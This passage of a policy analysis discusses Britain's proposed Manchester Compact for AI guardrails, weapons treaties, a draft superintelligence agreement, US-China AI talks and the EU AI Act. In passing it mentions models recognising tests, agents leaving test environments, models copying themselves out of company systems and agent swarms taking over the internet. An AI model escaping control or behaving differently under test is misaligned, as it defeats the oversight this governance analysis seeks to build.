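The Manchester Compact, named after the city that will host the G20 summit in November 2027, would be based on these principles. The table combines the wording of the Prime Minister's Office with Burnham's explanations to the committee.

| Principle | What it asks for | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene | How reliable control must be, and who can order a company to stop |
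| Transparency | Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, the deadline, and what can stay secret |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the company | Who chooses the experts, and what happens after a failed check |
| Shared benefit, or "AI for good" | Developers build AI for science and medicine and keep it from bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and how countries would share the benefits |

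The first principle makes two demands, one much harder to meet than the other. Developers can already monitor a model and switch it off, though imperfectly, but nobody can guarantee that a frontier model will do what people want. If the compact required that guarantee before release, no current frontier model would qualify, but if the guarantee were only an aim, every developer could claim to share it.

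A useful standard would need a numerical limit that testers can check. For example, it might allow a model to take a forbidden action in at most one of every 1,000 runs. To be 95% confident that a model met this standard, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The AI Security Institute's follow-up study used 100 exercises, and with 100 clean runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Even 3,000 clean runs would be weak evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested.

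Burnham worried most about AI that builds better AI without human involvement, but none of the four principles expressly limits this. If a company used a model only internally to develop the next one, checks before release would come too late. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, listed controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop, among the gaps in British regulation. Burnham's phrase "control at every level" might cover both, but a company could easily read it more narrowly.

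Byrne raised a serious problem with the second principle at the hearing. Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluation by METR of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. A government may need exactly those details to judge the danger. Companies could report them in confidence, but an American company would be unlikely to want to send them to a group that includes China and Russia. The compact might therefore need one set of facts for the public, another for all its members and a third for the developer's own government.

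Negotiators could copy a reporting deadline from Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. They would still have to decide whether an AI agent that leaves its test environment without harming anyone has caused an incident. If such near misses do not count, governments may learn of a fault only after it has hurt someone.

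Companies are closest to accepting the third principle, since Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators continuing access. But the AI Security Institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release, and warn that its access, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat. Washington could also cut off that access, since another order like the one in June could shut out British testers unless the Commerce Department exempted them.

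Burnham's fourth principle is that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". A company that publishes an open-weight model cannot do this, so a strict version of the principle would conflict with American support for such models and with the business of several Chinese developers. It might also disappoint India and other G20 members that want wider access to AI. A milder version could restrict only models with dangerous abilities, but governments would have to agree on how to measure those abilities.

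Some of the detail may come in proposed standards that the AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The United States will hand the G20 presidency to Britain at that meeting. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation and said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom.

### Why November 2027 may be too late

Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the Manchester summit (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). The summit is a year away, and a developer that releases a model every four months would release three more by then. Amodei forecasts that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet by September 2027, two months before the summit. Burnham spoke to Amodei two days before the hearing and evidently takes such warnings seriously, though the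 forecast may well be wrong.

An early start would have to rely mostly on voluntary steps. Companies could admit evaluators and report incidents without waiting for the leaders, and testing institutes could agree on methods. These steps could not bind a company that refused. Burnham's plans may also change, as Barker (2026) suggested in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* after Burnham's first four months in office.

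### Why a British law has to wait

When the committee asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a law. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for comprehensive AI legislation, and on 20 November the government responded by emphasising the role of existing regulators, Business Quarter reported. Narayan, the AI minister, had written to Byrne that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions" (Narayan, 2026).

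There are good reasons for this order. Most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could withhold its models from Britain. Developers could also meet one shared standard more cheaply than twenty national ones. Ministers may also worry, though Burnham did not give this reason, that a new law aimed at American companies could worsen the dispute over digital regulation that helped to stall Britain's technology agreement with Washington.

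Britain could pass a short law now without getting in the way of a later agreement. The EU and South Korea wrote binding rules without waiting for the G20. The law could give the AI Security Institute the right to examine frontier models offered in Britain and require developers to report serious incidents. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the law would reach at least one leading developer directly. It would also strengthen Burnham's case, because he is asking other governments to support verification that his own government cannot compel.

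The government has done more to defend against attacks. Its latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This money may reduce the damage from dangerous AI, but it does not require developers to make their models safer.

### A different policy for weapons

Britain wants its armed forces to use more AI. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web", on which the government plans to spend more than £1 billion. The web would link sensors, commanders and weapons, so that a satellite or ship could find a target and a drone or jet could attack it soon afterwards. Britain endorsed the REAIM declaration in February 2026, but in the Geneva talks it reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

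Britain's position on autonomous weapons can be consistent with Burnham's proposal. The British government thinks that humanitarian law already regulates such weapons, whereas no comparable body of law governs an AI agent in peacetime, so it can reasonably want new rules only for agents. Also, G20 agreements do not create legal duties, so unless the compact led to a treaty, Britain would be seeking a voluntary agreement on frontier AI, much as it did on weapons.

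A faulty British weapon would mostly hurt people in other countries, so self-interest may also help explain the difference, though it would not justify it.

The position is harder to defend when a frontier model becomes part of a weapon or of software that proposes targets. Burnham has said that humans must "always retain control over AI systems", with no exception for armed forces. But in September, British diplomats argued in Geneva that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls on a weapon. The four principles do not specify whether they cover military use. If they don't cover it, a model that helps a hospital schedule operations could face stricter checks than one that helps an army choose targets, but if they do, Britain would have to let outsiders examine some of its most secret systems.

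A workable compromise would apply the compact to the developer. Independent experts would check the general model before the defence ministry bought it, and the ministry would test the military version itself. This would preserve some secrecy, but it would not show whether operators had time to question the software's recommendations.

The next two years of weapons talks will show whether Britain's position is principled. Negotiators are likely to discuss recording attacks, investigating errors and being able to intervene, which resemble what Burnham asks of AI companies. Britain could still argue that armed forces should report some incidents only in confidence. But it would be inconsistent to require a company to report promptly when its agent breaks into a network, while rejecting any comparable duty for an army whose drone hits a clinic.

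### Whether Britain can be the broker

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help.

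These roles could conflict, because organising middle powers means building a group, and a broker between Washington and Beijing has to avoid looking like the leader of a rival one. Kendall's assurance to Washington in April shows that ministers were aware of this. They could reduce the conflict by coordinating first on test methods, which do not require anyone to take a side.

Britain also has to persuade China that it is neutral, even though it signed the American-backed San Francisco Declaration in November and is one of Washington's closest military allies. But the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control over AI. Governments can discuss a shared fear without much trust, but inspections would require it.

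Britain needs something to offer Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to British AI infrastructure companies, such as Fractile and OLIX, and to British strengths in AI for scientific research. These could become useful leverage, but American developers can probably manage without them for now. The AI Security Institute, which is far better funded than its American counterpart, is a better asset today. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which might value British tests even if they distrusted British diplomacy.

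According to Enikos, Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did when Britain last chaired the G20, after the financial crisis of 2008. The leaders who met in London in 2009 set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards but has no power to make law, so governments put the standards into their own rules. The compact could work the same way, with the AI Security Institute and its partners proposing tests and each government deciding how to enforce them.

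The comparison is encouraging about the form of an agreement but less so about its timing. By 2009 the crisis had already hurt most of the G20, and regulators knew how to measure a bank's capital. Governments have no equally settled way to measure whether people can control an AI model. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could bring about global coordination on AI. The November attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry was serious, but it hurt only one country and is unlikely to have the same effect on the others.

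Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have responded publicly to the proposal in its first days, and no other G20 government is known to have endorsed it. According to Enikos's summary, Politico expected American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within the British government to cause difficulty. Burnham has tried to make the plan sound familiar in Washington, telling the committee that "guardrails" was "President Trump's phrase". His four principles do not call for a new international body, which American officials would surely reject, but they do call for American companies to admit independent experts, some of whom might be foreign.

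The Miami meeting should give the first real indication of the American position. The United States chairs it and has the most influence over the draft of any joint statement. Even one sentence supporting human control of AI would give Burnham a basis for seeking an agreement. Without such a sentence, he would start his presidency with only a British proposal.

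## Whether rules can work without the United States

Britain's Manchester Compact needs American consent. So did a weapons treaty in Geneva, and *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reported that talks there failed to deliver binding rules. Allies that want firmer rules have three main options. They can write a treaty with other willing states and hope that Washington joins later, let the United States and China reach an agreement and then accept it, or use access to their markets to impose rules on American companies.

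### A treaty among willing states

States have twice bypassed the CCW to ban a weapon. In 1996 its parties failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, and less than six months later Canada invited interested governments to Ottawa. They adopted a treaty within a year. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions a decade later, with a core group of seven states, three of which had stockpiles. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigned for both bans, explains that a two-thirds majority could have decided disputes in either negotiation. Nobody ever called a vote, but no single government could block either text. The UN General Assembly also used majority voting to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons.

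| Treaty | Time to negotiate | Who stayed out | Makers and users in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Under a year | The United States, Russia, China, India and others | Many former producers |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 15 months | The United States, Russia, China, Israel and others | Two-thirds of users and producers |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Seven months | Every nuclear-armed state | No nuclear-armed state |

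Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster-munition and nuclear treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. According to Bot Mutiny, Docherty dismissed the American proposal of five years. The precedents support the 15-month estimate for talks among willing governments. If such talks began in January 2027, they could finish by April 2028, within the period the CCW's parties have set for their own work. But 15 months covers only the negotiation. Campaigners had worked for a landmine ban since 1992, and the cluster-munition treaty took effect more than two years after states adopted it.

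Both treaties seem to have influenced some non-members, though not reliably. Human Rights Watch counted only one American cluster-munition strike between 2008 and 2021, and credited the cluster-munition treaty. The American company Textron stopped making the CBU-105 in 2016, citing falling orders and difficulty getting approval for foreign sales. In 2023, however, the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, and a year later it approved sending anti-personnel mines. Russia has used both weapons heavily there. Some of the earlier restraint may have had other causes, since American forces had largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, six years before the mine treaty.

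The five countries that have left the landmine treaty since 2025 are only about 3% of its members, but all border Russian territory and thought they might need mines. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay. Members have to give six months' notice to leave, and cannot complete a withdrawal while at war. Ukraine therefore announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

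The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty show that it did restrain its members, because these governments left openly before preparing to use mines. They also show that members may leave a ban if they come to think their survival depends on the weapon. This is a serious problem for a ban on autonomous drones, which are probably more useful than mines.

A treaty that limited where and how long drones could search would give a frightened government less reason to leave. The cluster-munition treaty offers a precedent. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one can detect and engage a single target, disable itself and meet other conditions. This allowed Germany to keep an artillery shell whose two submunitions search for armoured vehicles.

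Allies should not count on the United States joining later. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and the United States did not ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war until 1975. It has stayed out of the landmine treaty for 29 years.

A weapons treaty can win a large vote and still have little effect if the states that have the weapons do not join. In 2017, 122 states voted for the nuclear ban treaty and only the Netherlands voted against it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not obliged anyone to dismantle a warhead. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness. Its seven leading sponsors include few large arms makers, and France, Germany, Turkey and South Korea reportedly resisted a binding law in Geneva. Bot Mutiny reports that China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, but China's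 narrow definition of an autonomous weapon could exempt most of its arsenal.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments obtained changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and most eventually joined, though France and China stayed out until 1992. US allies could hope to influence a similar agreement on AI, but probably only after the two leading AI powers had settled its main terms.

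In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft for frontier AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt development until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. The agreement would work as follows:

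1. The United States and China form an executive council, which can admit other states with power over AI development. A technical body coordinates the limits and inspections.
2. Members ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. They must approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone.
3. Police and intelligence agencies locate existing AI chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Members also track new chips as factories produce them.
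4. Members ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000.
5. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models, which remains legal, or training new ones. Tamper-resistant monitors on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections.
6. Members prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers help to detect breaches.
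7. Members put pressure on states that refuse to join, through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

The draft's limit on training is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public in 2025, was trained with about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep letting developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

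Small groups of chips are a possible loophole. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a group of 16 would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Eight such groups, hidden and working together, could reach the ban threshold in three months, using chips that cost about $4 million in total. Training across separate sites would be less efficient, but a determined government or company could afford it. The agreement would therefore depend on intelligence agencies and informers as well as inspectors.

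Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, that it would mean giving up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and that inspections could leak secrets. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices and risks. A government that put the chance at one in 10,000 might well refuse to join, so support for the agreement depends heavily on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is.

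The draft also gives allies an important but subordinate role. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Allies would therefore have to enforce limits they had little part in writing. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could bargain for seats on the council, because tracking new chips would require their companies' cooperation.

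### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed to much less. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. They also agreed to set up the channel for reporting AI incidents.

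*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares these arrangements to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made rivals less likely to misread each other. The arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and do not restrain AI development, so Lonergan does not regard them as arms control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on American television that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

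These two statements set different standards. A munition might not be allowed to choose its own target if people must be involved in every decision, but a drone could still choose and destroy a truck by itself if they must be involved only in major actions. Bessent then summarised the agreement as requiring a person's involvement before either side launches a "major military operation", which suggests he meant the weaker standard. Involvement can also mean very little, as with the operator who has 3.6 seconds to approve each target.

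China's account was different. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it did not report any agreement on military use. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

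The understanding did not soften American opposition to binding rules either. In Geneva that week, the United States mentioned the two leaders' discussions but remained reluctant to accept a treaty, as Bot Mutiny reported.

A spoken promise is easy to abandon. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. Trump and Xi could make this promise somewhat stronger by putting it in writing when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

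Two scholars had already suggested what a written version might contain. In September the Brookings Institution published Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, with proposals by its own Melanie Sisson and by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. They take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their ideas separately:

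- Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang proposed to bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

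The shared definition may be the most useful of these, because without it the two governments could use the same words to justify very different weapons. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalled that Chinese officials did not take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and said they may need days to agree on a response. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

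### Rules for companies that sell in allied markets

The EU's AI Act is the main test of whether US allies can use access to their markets to control American developers. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A year later, the EU's AI Office gained the power to order developers to withdraw a model and to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

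The Act has changed what companies report. Under the voluntary code that supplements it, a developer assesses each of its riskiest models for loss of control and three other dangers, and sends the AI Office a report around the time of release. After a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems, the developer should make a first report within five days. Signatories include Amazon and Microsoft, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds it.

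It is much harder to find a case where the Act made an American developer redesign or hold back a frontier model. The leading companies already had safety policies, and OpenAI cited its own standards, not European law, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta withheld some new models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with European regulators was mostly about data protection.

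The EU has also delayed or dropped some of its plans:

- The code for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 and appeared in July.
- In February 2025 the European Commission announced the withdrawal of a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages. It gave the lack of any likely agreement as its reason.
- In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

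The Commission did not propose to postpone the main duties for frontier developers, so the part of the Act most relevant to loss of control has survived better than some others. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether it will use them against a major American company.

Market access gives allies limited power. Suppose an American developer makes a profit of €10 billion a year in the EU. It would accept safety tests that cost €1 billion. But if the EU required it to slow its development everywhere, and it expected to lose €15 billion a year to faster rivals, it would do better to leave Europe. If Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada adopted the same rule, and the company made a combined profit of another €10 billion a year there, it would have a reason to stay. Allies could therefore set stricter rules by acting together, although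 this might also provoke a stronger reaction from Washington.

European law also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it might not apply to a model that an American company uses only internally to design its successor.

### Why weapons and frontier AI give different answers

A treaty can do some good without the United States, because dozens of countries build military drones. If Turkey and South Korea agreed to limit how long their munitions search for targets, civilians would be safer from those weapons whatever the United States did. Suppose treaty members carried out 30% of the world's autonomous strikes and made mistakes at the same rate as non-members. If the treaty halved the members' mistakes, the world total would fall by 15%. The benefit would grow as more producers joined.

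In 2025 the United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in the large AI clusters that Epoch AI could track. A treaty without them would cover about a tenth of that computing power, and even less of the work on the most advanced models. Partial coverage also gives little protection against loss of control, because a single model that escaped in California or Beijing could damage networks in every member state.

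| Approach | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty among willing states | Useful, particularly if large drone makers join | Covers very little development |
| Agreement led by the United States and China | Covers two major armed forces, but many other producers would have to join | Could cover nearly all development |
| Rules for allied markets | Little direct effect, since the EU's AI Act exempts military systems | Can require tests and reports, but probably not a halt |

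An ally that wants limits on weapons therefore has a good reason to start without the United States. Its treaty might also influence American manufacturers, which would want to keep selling to members' armed forces. An ally that wants limits on frontier AI development needs the United States and China to take part. In the meantime, it can use access to its market to obtain information and better testing.

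### How governments could check compliance

Members of the landmine treaty report each year on their stockpiles and have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Campaigners publish their own annual survey of mine use. Similar counts of drones would reveal little about their autonomy, which depends on software.

An army could keep its software and attack logs secret but allow later checks by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each file in advance. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After a suspicious strike, investigators could ask for the originals and see whether they matched the fingerprints. This would expose later tampering, but it would not prove that a log was complete or accurate to begin with, so investigators could also compare it with wreckage, radio recordings and witnesses' accounts.

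These checks are weaker than counting missiles, but they may be enough for a treaty that mainly requires care, records and investigations. They would be less convincing for a total ban, because an army could hide a forbidden software mode until a war began.

Large AI training runs are easier to detect than small ones. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators, while a group of 16 chips needs only about as much as ten electric kettles. Inspectors could therefore monitor the largest projects fairly well, but they would need other sources of information to find small ones. Research is even harder to monitor, because a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads or files.

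The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model for testing, but American companies keep most of their staff and their most advanced systems in the United States. The US government could forbid them to share a model, as it did in June. Even without such an order, a company may submit a less capable version for testing than the one it uses internally.

The understanding Bessent described would be the hardest to check. To verify that a person had decided to launch an operation, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their command centres, which neither military is likely to allow. After an accident, however, either government could show the other its sealed records, which would be more convincing than a denial over a hotline.
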